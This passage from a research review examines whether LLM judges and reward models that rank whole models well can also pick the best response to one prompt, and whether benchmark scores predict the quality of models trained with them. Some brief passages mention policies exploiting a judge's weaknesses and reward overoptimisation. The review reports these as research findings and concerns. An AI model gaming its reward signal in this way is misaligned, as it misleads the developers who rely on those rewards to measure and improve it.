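Vossler and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails with three or more score levels, even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose all of model A's responses deserve a 2 out of 3, while 60% of B's deserve a 1 and 40% deserve a 3. A's true average is 2.0 and B's is 1.8. If the judge scores 1s and 3s correctly but gives 90% of the 2s a score of 1, A's average falls to 1.1, below B's unchanged 1.8. When Vossler and colleagues allowed for doubt about the judge's quality on five real datasets, some rankings held up, such as those on GPQA's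 science questions, but others didn't, such as those on Omni-MATH's competition problems.

### A judge that only knows reputations

As an extreme case, suppose a judge recognises which model wrote a response, ignores the content, and returns that model's Chatbot Arena rating. Its ranking of models would match the human ranking perfectly. But it would give every response from a single policy the same score, so best-of-n would choose at random and every advantage in GRPO would be zero.

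Pairwise accuracy might not reveal that the reputation judge ignores the responses. With the models from the voting example, this judge would always pick A and so agree with people on 60% of pairs, close to the 65% for the judge that read the responses. It could score far higher when one model is much stronger than the other. To detect the problem, a test has to use pairs of responses from the same model.

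A real judge can pick up on a model's style, such as confident phrasing or tidy formatting. If better models tend to write that way, the style helps the judge rank models. It helps much less when the judge compares responses from a single policy that all share the style.

A judge can also be reliable about responses and unreliable about models. Suppose it tells good responses from bad ones very well but adds two points to everything model B writes. It could put B at the top of a leaderboard when B belongs near the bottom. If B is the policy, though, every response gets the same two points, so they cancel and the judge supplies good rewards. Gera, Boni, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, argue that tests on single responses, which usually ignore which model wrote them, miss this bias for or against particular models.

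A judge's bias towards model B cancels out in comparisons between B's responses only if it is the same for all of them. If the judge favors bullet points and B uses more of them than other models, B's responses with the most bullet points will still score higher than its others. The average bias towards B would look the same in both cases, so a team can't use a leaderboard to tell which kind of bias its judge has.

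### Evidence at both levels

The most direct evidence comes from *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). Five judges compared pairs of responses from 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, seeing each pair in both orders. Each comparison also had a human vote for one of the two responses. Han and Kim registered their predictions in advance. They expected the judges to agree poorly with single votes (median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the models well (median Kendall's tau above 0.8).

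| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Half of the prediction held. The median kappa was 0.217, far below the threshold, but the median tau was only 0.667. Combining weak verdicts produced a good ranking for two judges, a mediocre one for two others, and an almost useless one for GPT-6 Luna.

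The kappas are low partly because of the reference labels. Each comparison has only one visitor's vote, and people disagree. The judges also returned ties in 12% to 22% of cases, and each tie counted as a disagreement because Han and Kim had left out comparisons that visitors called a tie. Even so, a judge with a kappa of only 0.3 put 34 of 36 model pairs in the human order.

Han and Kim tested whether averaging is enough to explain these rankings. They simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones, but with disagreements scattered at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With only nine models, however, this test can't rule out bias, and other results suggest it. Compared with human voters, GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models by 0.245 on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models,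 while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

More verdicts didn't fix this. Han and Kim tested samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair on the 23 model pairs with the clearest human preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts each, while eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes. GPT-6 Luna failed to reproduce it reliably on 16 pairs at any sample size, possibly in part because it ran with reasoning turned off. These results make it a poor ranker of these models by the voters' standard, but they don't settle whether it could tell apart several responses from one model, since any uniform bias toward Anthropic's models would affect all of those responses equally.

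The study also gives a reason to doubt that twelve judges would make independent errors. Among comparisons where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three went against the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements with the human votes were independent, the rate would have been 3.5%. Some of the excess must come from odd votes that any sensible judge would go against. With only one vote per comparison, we can't tell how much.

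Gao and colleagues asked whether accuracy on single pairs predicts which judges will rank models well. They used AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences between responses from 22 models. They ordered their judges by pairwise accuracy, then used the same human labels and verdicts to rank the 22 models, and ordered the judges by how well those rankings matched. The two orders of judges differed substantially, although only the aggregation had changed. The order based on AlpacaFarm rankings was much closer to one based on Chatbot Arena rankings, which involved other prompts and models. The two kinds of test therefore seem to measure somewhat different abilities, but the abilities seem related, since a higher kappa never went with a lower tau in Han and Kim's small set of judges.

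The gap between response-level and model-level reliability also appears outside chatbot leaderboards. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and automatic ratings of the models' conduct on 300 samples. On single samples, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging by model improved agreement substantially, though it stayed poor for deference. Averaging also removes noise from the human ratings, so the automatic judges don't account for all of the improvement. But the researchers picked samples with a wide spread of scores, which tends to raise the single-sample correlations.

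### Closely matched models

A high rank correlation also depends on which models are in the ranking. If the model variance in the worked example fell from 0.04 to 0.004, the coefficient would drop from 0.85 to 0.37 with the same judge and the same 500 prompts.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) computed Kendall's tau between popular benchmarks and Chatbot Arena, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with close benchmark scores. They counted scores as close if the gap was within the size of improvement that recent papers typically report.

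| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Cut-off in points | Tau, pairs within the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.196 means that only about 60% of pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking. A researcher who reports a two-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore relying on a comparison that matches human judgment only slightly more often than chance.

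Part of this drop is unavoidable, because people also find close models hard to separate. To account for that, Gao and colleagues left out pairs whose Chatbot Arena ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, but agreement still fell sharply. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval prompts, tau was about 0.25 lower for pairs within roughly 40 rating points of each other, a gap at which the stronger model wins about 56% of votes.

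These are still comparisons between averages over hundreds of prompts, so they don't measure how well a judge separates single responses. But they show that the headline correlations depend largely on easy comparisons, and a policy's responses to one prompt are seldom that easy to compare.

Brocai and Becker (2026) explain in *Pair Difficulty Matters* why rankings depend so much on the easy pairs, those in which the two competitors are far apart in strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the difference in strength between the two competitors. An error on a close pair therefore has almost no effect on the ranking, while an error on a distant pair distorts it. They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings got steadily worse as errors moved from close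 pairs to distant ones.

They then had six small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and compared the rankings with teachers' judgements. When the presentation order changed, Gemma 3 4B kept the same verdict on only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 nano did so on 78%. Yet their rankings were about equally good, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the judges and two sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking quality well (0.90), but consistency on close pairs hardly did (0.25, which could easily be chance).

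Brocai and Becker conclude that people shouldn't reject a judge for being inconsistent on close pairs. That advice seems right for ranking but would be risky for rewards, because when a policy answers the same prompt several times, many of the resulting pairs are close. On the closest quarter of pairs, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 9% of the time. If a team counted the rest as ties, as is common, this judge would provide almost no signal about which of two similar responses to reward.

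## How well do judges pick the best of several responses to one prompt?

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, so researchers can check a judge's choices without any training. Landesberg's largest such test used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four candidate responses. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, which Landesberg lists as GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. The reference labels were stored quality scores between 0 and 1.

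The main outcome is recovery:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for a perfect judge.

Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval: 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, while random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

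### Prompt averages and deviations

Each response's score is the average for its prompt plus the response's deviation from that average. Picking the best response to a prompt depends only on the deviations, but the overall correlation also depends on the prompt averages.

Suppose two prompts have two responses each. The reference scores are 0.8 and 0.9 for the easy prompt, and 0.2 and 0.3 for the hard one. A judge scores the same responses 0.9 and 0.8 on the easy prompt, and 0.3 and 0.2 on the hard one. The overall correlation is 0.95, because the judge can tell which prompt got better answers. But it picks the worse response on both prompts, so its within-prompt correlation is −1.

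The two parts combine as follows:

r_overall = √(b_S b_O) × r_between + √(w_S w_O) × r_within

Here b is the share of variance between prompts, w is the share within prompts, S stands for the judge's scores and O for the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of prompt averages is r_between, and the correlation between the deviations from those averages is r_within. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and r_within was 0.27.

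With these figures, the formula gives a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. If the judge had kept its prompt averages but ordered the responses to each prompt at random, its overall correlation would have fallen only from 0.47 to 0.41. With a perfect within-prompt correlation, it would have risen to 0.63. An overall correlation can therefore seem acceptable whether the judge is useless or excellent at picking the best response to a prompt.

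Inferring how individuals behave from how groups behave is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950 with US census data. Regions with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less literate than people born in the US. This happened because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was already high. In Landesberg's data, prompts correspond to regions and responses correspond to people.

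### How much recovery a correlation should bring

Under idealised conditions, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation ρ between the judge's score S and the true quality O of a response. These conditions are that the n candidates are independent and that S and O are jointly normal, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A response with judge score s then has an expected quality of ρs. Since the judge picks the highest score, the expected quality of its choice is ρ × E[max S]. A perfect selector would get E[max O], and a random choice would get 0. S and O have the same distribution, so their expected maxima are equal and cancel:

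recovery = ρ × E[max S] / E[max O] = ρ

The best of four candidates is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A judge with ρ = 0.27 picks a response that averages 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is 27% of the possible gain. More candidates would increase the gain in quality, but the judge would still achieve only 27% of what is possible.

The measured recovery was 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to tied scores, non-normal tails and noise that varies with quality. Another table in the paper lists within-prompt correlations of 0.17, 0.42 and 0.76 as necessary for 25%, 50% and 75% recovery. The formula gives 17%, 42% and 76% for those correlations, so the table predicts more recovery than the formula at the two lower ones. The table also seems to overestimate recovery for the main judge, which had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered less than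 25%.

Landesberg also tried five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, which allows a better check.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
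| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

For all five, recovery is within about six percentage points of what the formula predicts. The result for GPT-5.2 shows that low recovery isn't inevitable. But the formula fits some other datasets badly. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%, while on HelpSteer2, a set of rated response pairs, the correlation was 0.62 and recovery was 50%. A team needs to know recovery, and can compute it from the same labels it would use to compute a within-prompt correlation.

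### Ties

The main judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave tied scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the top score 99% of the time, so the judge could rule out weaker candidates, but the final choice was nearly always random. Landesberg gives the example of four responses worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the choice is 0.74.

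A simulation in the same paper suggests that having only 20 score levels matters little. Rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, and even five levels left it at 40.8%. A bigger problem is that judges give the same few scores repeatedly. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that 61% of the judge's scores in a public sample from a closely related dataset were exactly 0.85.

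Ties were also most common among similar responses. In Sood's sample, the judge tied 12 of 14 pairs in which both responses came from the same model with the same instructions. It tied only 2 of 20 pairs in which one response came from a model set up to be unhelpful. These samples are tiny, but the pattern is a problem for a reward signal, which has to distinguish between responses from a single policy.

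Averaging repeated scores breaks many ties but improves the judge's choices only slightly. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response, the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The judge evidently had no reliable preference among many of the tied responses.

### Comparing responses directly

Another way to avoid ties is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs in a best-of-2 task.

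| Method | Tied pairs | Agreement with the reference when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. The direct comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. The recovery figures in the table are somewhat high because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad response.

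The advantage of comparing responses in pairs disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for how much computation the judging took. Scoring four responses separately takes four calls, while comparing every pair takes six, and each of those six calls includes two responses. Landesberg therefore also simulated a version with only four comparisons, to match the number of tokens (units of text) that separate scoring used.

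| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, one score per response | Recovery, all six pairs | Recovery, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Direct comparison did worse for both judges, even though it used about twice as many tokens. Landesberg concludes that the value of direct comparison depends on the judge and the task.

### Which model was the judge?

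GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% in the smaller test but 21.0% in the main one. The smaller test's sample size is unlikely to explain this 59-point gap, because scaling up the main test's interval for forty prompts gives a margin of only about 25 points.

An earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), offers a possible explanation. It appears to use the same Arena prompts and models. Its judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. If the later paper reused those scores, the 21.0% measures how well GPT-4.1 nano predicts GPT-5's ratings.

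Two other results fit this reading. In a separate test against GPT-5.2's labels, GPT-4.1 nano's correlation was 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main judge's 0.47 and 0.27, although nano's recovery in that test was only 2%. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.87 with the stored scores would also be less surprising if its predecessor had produced them. If this reading is right, the large gain from direct comparison might come partly from using a stronger judge for the comparisons than for the separate scores. This is an inference from the two papers, and neither confirms it.

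The split between prompt averages and deviations holds whichever model was the judge. But the 21.0% shouldn't count as evidence about GPT-5, and the reference labels probably aren't human opinions. When Landesberg used objective labels, marking answers to 512 mathematics problems correct or incorrect, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was still only 30%.

If the data are the same, the scores were much better for ranking policies than for selecting responses. Landesberg and Narayan averaged the raw judge scores by policy and got 91% of policy pairs in the right order. That is almost as high as possible, because two of the five policies were copies of the same model, which no judge could reliably order. Another policy was a deliberately bad model, which made four of the ten pairs easy. Used to select responses, the same scores would have achieved only about a fifth of the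 possible gain.

### Figures that improve while selection doesn't

The deliberately bad model also shows how a test can inflate a judge's score. When Landesberg added its responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original four candidates. The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the untied pairs that included a bad response, but only 67.6% of the other untied pairs.

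Recovery rose too, from 21.0% to 67.2%. A random choice now sometimes picks the bad response, so a judge can get much of the possible gain over random choice just by avoiding that response. Recovery is therefore informative only if the candidates resemble those the judge will choose from in practice.

Recalibration can also raise the correlation without improving selection. One common method, isotonic regression, learns from labelled examples how to convert judge scores into estimates of the reference score. A higher judge score never gets a lower estimate, so the judge picks the same winner as before, apart from ties. Averaged over the five judges in Landesberg's comparison, the method improved the overall correlation by 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

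A version of recalibration that also used response length could change the order of the responses. It raised recovery by 2.6 points but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points. Length broke ties, but often in favour of the worse response. Recalibration is still useful for estimating a model's average quality, which is what Landesberg and Narayan used it for.

### Choosing among one model's responses

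In practice, all the candidates usually come from the same model with the same instructions, but only two of the four in the main test did. Landesberg ran a pilot of the usual case with 24 prompts and four new responses to each from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2's scores were the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be much higher.

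*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides much more evidence on this case with a benchmark called JETTS. It uses responses from eight models. Four answered prompts in mathematics, coding and instruction following, two answered only the mathematics prompts, and two answered only the coding prompts. Each model gave ten responses to a prompt. It produced one, the greedy response, by always taking the most probable next token, and the other nine with some randomness. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters then chose among the ten responses.

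They measured each judge's gain from the greedy response, since a user could have that without any judge:

helpfulness = (judge's pick − greedy response) / (best pick − greedy response)

The greedy response was better than the average one, so a random choice scored −0.193. The ten judges scored between −0.149 and 0.177, and four scored below zero, which is worse than taking the greedy response. Measured from a random choice instead, the judges recovered roughly 4% to 31% of the possible gain. These percentages are approximate because the scores are averages over many models and datasets.

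Judges helped most with instruction following and somewhat with mathematics, but they mostly made code worse. On two mathematics sets, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer among the ten responses.

JETTS also shows that a test with responses from different models can hide a judge's weakness. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that pairs such responses, the 8-billion-parameter version of the judge Skywork-Critic was only 4% less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. On JETTS, the smaller version's helpfulness was 0.039, against 0.177 for the larger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that style often reveals which response is better when two different models wrote the pair, and that this clue is weaker when one model wrote both.

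In JETTS, direct comparison usually beat separate ratings, unlike in Landesberg's best-of-4 test, but it took 45 comparisons instead of ten ratings. The rating scales may explain part of the difference between the two results. The JETTS judges rated responses from 1 to 5, and the most lenient ones consistently gave all ten responses the same high rating, while Landesberg's judges had a scale of 0 to 100.

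Newer results are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n selection in 32 settings, with two small policies, two judges, medical and scientific questions, and between 4 and 40 responses per question. The judge's choice beat a single response in every setting. On a 100-point scale, the average gain was 7.8 points with four responses and 17.2 points with 40, which is 2.2 times as large. If recovery stayed constant, as in the idealised calculation above, the gain would be 2.1 times as large, so these judges' recovery does not seem to have fallen as the number of candidates grew.

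But their task was easier than judging an open-ended answer unaided. Each judge received the criteria that a stronger model then used to grade the selected response. The result shows how well a judge can choose when it has the grading criteria, which a chatbot developer often can't specify for each prompt.

Accuracy on pairs is also a weaker guide to selection when there are more candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI research agents, includes a test where judges must pick the one verified answer over four to seven flawed alternatives. They were less accurate on this test than on single pairs. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the right answer has to outscore every alternative and random guessing succeeds 12.5% to 20% of the time instead of 50%.

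Some benchmark builders now report how well judges compare responses to the same prompt. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) generally computes accuracy and rank correlations separately for each prompt's responses and then averages them, so a judge can't improve its results just by giving higher scores to responses to easy prompts.

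## Does agreement with a leaderboard predict how good a model the judge will train?

The most direct way to test a judge as a source of rewards is to train a model with it and ask people whether the model got better. This is expensive, so teams usually test the judge on existing responses and hope the result predicts how well it will train a model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the expensive test to see which cheaper tests predict its results. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on rewards from a judge that has learned human preferences.) Agreement with a leaderboard, one of the cheaper tests, predicted almost nothing about how people rated the trained models.

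### Nine judges and nine trained models

Frick and colleagues used each of nine popular reward models as a judge to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena users, and each judge scored all the responses. For each prompt, the judge's top-scoring response became the preferred example, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The random places were the same for every judge. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy on each judge's pairs. For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors compared the nine trained models with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. Their 12,190 votes were used to rate each model.

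For the tests that don't require training a model, Frick and colleagues used 16,038 Arena votes on responses from 20 well-known models. They computed each judge's pairwise accuracy on these votes, leaving out ties, and the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of the 20 models and the human ordering. Both measures use the same verdicts and votes but aggregate them differently.

Preference Proxy Evaluations also includes a test that comes closer to what a reward has to do. One model answered the same question 32 times, each response was marked right or wrong against an answer key, and the judge had to pick the right response from a pair. The collection has 2,555 such sets of responses, covering knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following.

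| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation with the human ranking | Right answer picked, one model's responses | Rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
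| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

The original model's rating was 1178. Across the nine judges, the trained model's rating has a correlation of 0.71 with pairwise accuracy, 0.60 with the right-answer test and −0.05 with the Spearman column. Using Kendall's tau instead of Spearman gives 0.06. These correlations, calculated from the paper's tables, match the pattern that Frick and colleagues describe.

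The right-answer test was not the best predictor of training results, even though it compares responses from a single model. Frick and colleagues think this is because Arena visitors don't always prefer the correct answer. A test therefore needs both the right kind of comparison and reference labels that reflect what the trained model will be judged on.

A judge's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the trained model's rating better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues computed accuracy separately for categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. When they scored each judge mainly by its weakest categories, the correlation between that score and the trained model's rating reached 0.80. They guess that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

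### A judge that ranked well and taught nothing

Of the nine judges, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the leaderboard's ranking, reversing only 15 of the 190 pairs of models (Kendall's tau 0.84). But it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, and training on its choices produced no measurable improvement. The trained model scored 1173 (95% interval: 1163 to 1182), and the original scored 1178 (1168 to 1187).

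InternLM2-7B-Reward reversed 41 of the 190 pairs, which would rule it out for most leaderboards. But it agreed with 62.1% of votes, and the model trained with it scored 1204 (1194 to 1212), clearly above the original. This score is 31 points higher than that of the model trained with the Skywork judge, enough to win about 54% of votes between the two. On hard prompts only, the judges' Spearman correlations were closer, at 0.89 for Skywork and 0.83 for InternLM2, but their accuracies were still 56.2% and 62.1%.

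This is what we would expect from the variance components. The ranking averages about 84 comparisons for each pair of models, while the DPO data required the judge to choose among 16 responses from one model. On right-answer pairs from a single model, the Skywork judge ranked last of the nine judges.

A judge can also be both accurate and good at ranking models. The five most accurate judges on the full list were prompted language models or panels of them, and each had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.93. Frick and colleagues didn't train with any of these, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about prompted judges as reward signals.

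Accuracy on human votes can also reflect a preference for length. A rule that always prefers the longer response matched 59.8% of votes, a higher share than three of the nine judges matched, although it ranked the models poorly (0.34). When Frick and colleagues adjusted the trained models' ratings for style, accuracy on votes predicted those ratings slightly less well, while the right-answer tests predicted them as well as before.

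In a post about their benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, and Spearman correlation may suit tasks that rank models.

### How much nine judges can show

With nine judges, the 95% interval is roughly 0.09 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.71, and −0.69 to 0.63 for a correlation of −0.05. A moderate link between leaderboard agreement and training results could therefore have gone unnoticed.

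The Skywork judge is an extreme case, but the contrast holds without it, with correlations of 0.65 for accuracy and 0.14 for Spearman. The two Athene judges matter much more. They had the highest accuracies and trained the best models, and without them the correlation drops to 0.28 for accuracy and −0.62 for Spearman. (Four of the paper's authors also helped build Athene, though the voters didn't know which model was which.) Seven judges are too few to make either number reliable, but the case for accuracy clearly depends on two related judges, while the case against leaderboard agreement does not.

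All nine judges scored well on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Choosing only strong judges narrows the range of accuracy and makes any correlation harder to see. Among these judges, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to train worse models.

Frick and colleagues used one base model and one training method, DPO. The policy learned from responses written before training began, so it could not adapt to the judge by producing new responses that exploited the judge's mistakes. They warn that methods in which the judge scores new responses during training may need a judge with different qualities. The judges and models are also from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

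### How well accuracy itself predicts training

Two other studies from 2024 suggest that pairwise accuracy, the obvious alternative to leaderboard agreement, is an imperfect guide to how good a model a judge will train. Both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy keeps writing new responses during training and learns from the judge's score for each. PPO compares each score with a learned estimate of the expected reward, rather than with a group average as GRPO does.

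Because nobody knows a response's true quality, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models as stand-ins for the truth. They trained ten on the same kind of data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the truth while the other nine acted as judges, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the policy's improvement when trained on the judge by its improvement when trained on the truth. This ratio is the training equivalent of recovery.

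Accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size. More worryingly, judges with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

If a judge's errors were pure random noise, its accuracy would determine how much true quality to expect from each extra point of judge score (half a point at 75% accuracy). But Wen and colleagues found that selecting harder with a judge of a given accuracy hardly lowered true quality for some sources of truth and lowered it noticeably for others. The judges' errors must have differed in kind as well as in number.

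Wen and colleagues also looked for better ways to measure accuracy. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67, and a within-prompt Kendall's tau raised it to 0.69. These gains are small, and when the number of human comparisons was held fixed, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO. Testing on responses from the policy itself didn't consistently help either, which counts somewhat against the advice to measure reliability on those responses. But this may be because the ten judges had the same starting model and differed only in their random label errors, so a judge that was bad on one model's responses was probably bad on another's.

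This design's strength is that the truth is known exactly and the judges differ in a controlled way. But a reward model, not a person, defines the "truth", and the 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate judges train better models than the most accurate ones. They saved judges (reward models) at different points in training to get a range of accuracies, such as 64% to 77% for factuality. They used these judges to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. For each of relevance, factuality and completeness, the best model was trained by a judge in the middle of the accuracy range.

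Chen and colleagues' study is evidence that, in a small setting, the most accurate judge doesn't always train the best model, but it isn't a reason to look for a less accurate judge. Chen and colleagues scored the trained policies with three further reward models, whose accuracies were only 70% to 78%, about the same as the best judges in the experiment. No people rated the results. Judges that had trained for longer were also more accurate, so overtraining could be the cause. The researchers' explanation, that the best judges gave more varied rewards, held for relevance but not for factuality, where the best judge's rewards varied less. They say that the study needs repeating with other data and larger models.

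### Later tests with PPO

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also tested whether benchmark scores predict training results, but those discussed here all measure accuracy on responses rather than agreement with model rankings. The evidence that leaderboard agreement has a near-zero correlation with training results therefore still comes from the nine judges tested in 2024.

The largest of these studies, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), supports a distinction between selection and training. It introduced a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. Scores on the earlier *RM-Bench* (2024), which focuses on subtle errors and differences in style, also correlated with best-of-n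 gains in code and mathematics.

Malik and colleagues then used PPO with 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
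| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at best-of-16 selection, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO training. The best-of-16 and PPO averages aren't comparable because they cover different sets of tasks. Among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score barely changed the training result. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, which may hide some differences later in training.

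The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends on which judges are included. It is 0.72 across all 17 judges, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. A benchmark can therefore identify terrible judges and still be useless for choosing among decent ones. The negative correlation doesn't mean that better judges train worse models, since the mismatched judges also happened to be the highest scorers.

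Malik and colleagues also ran their reward models on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations. Among the same 14 decent judges, accuracy on those votes had a correlation of −0.29 with the PPO result. The best predictor in the 2024 experiment did not predict success here, though that experiment measured success by human votes and this one used task scores.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, attribute more of the problem to how benchmarks choose their responses. They compared 16 test designs for 14 reward models, mainly in mathematics. For each reward model, they measured overoptimisation as the gap in quality between its picks and a gold-standard selector's as the number of candidates grows to 1,024. They then measured how much of the variation in this gap each design's scores explained (r², the squared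 correlation).

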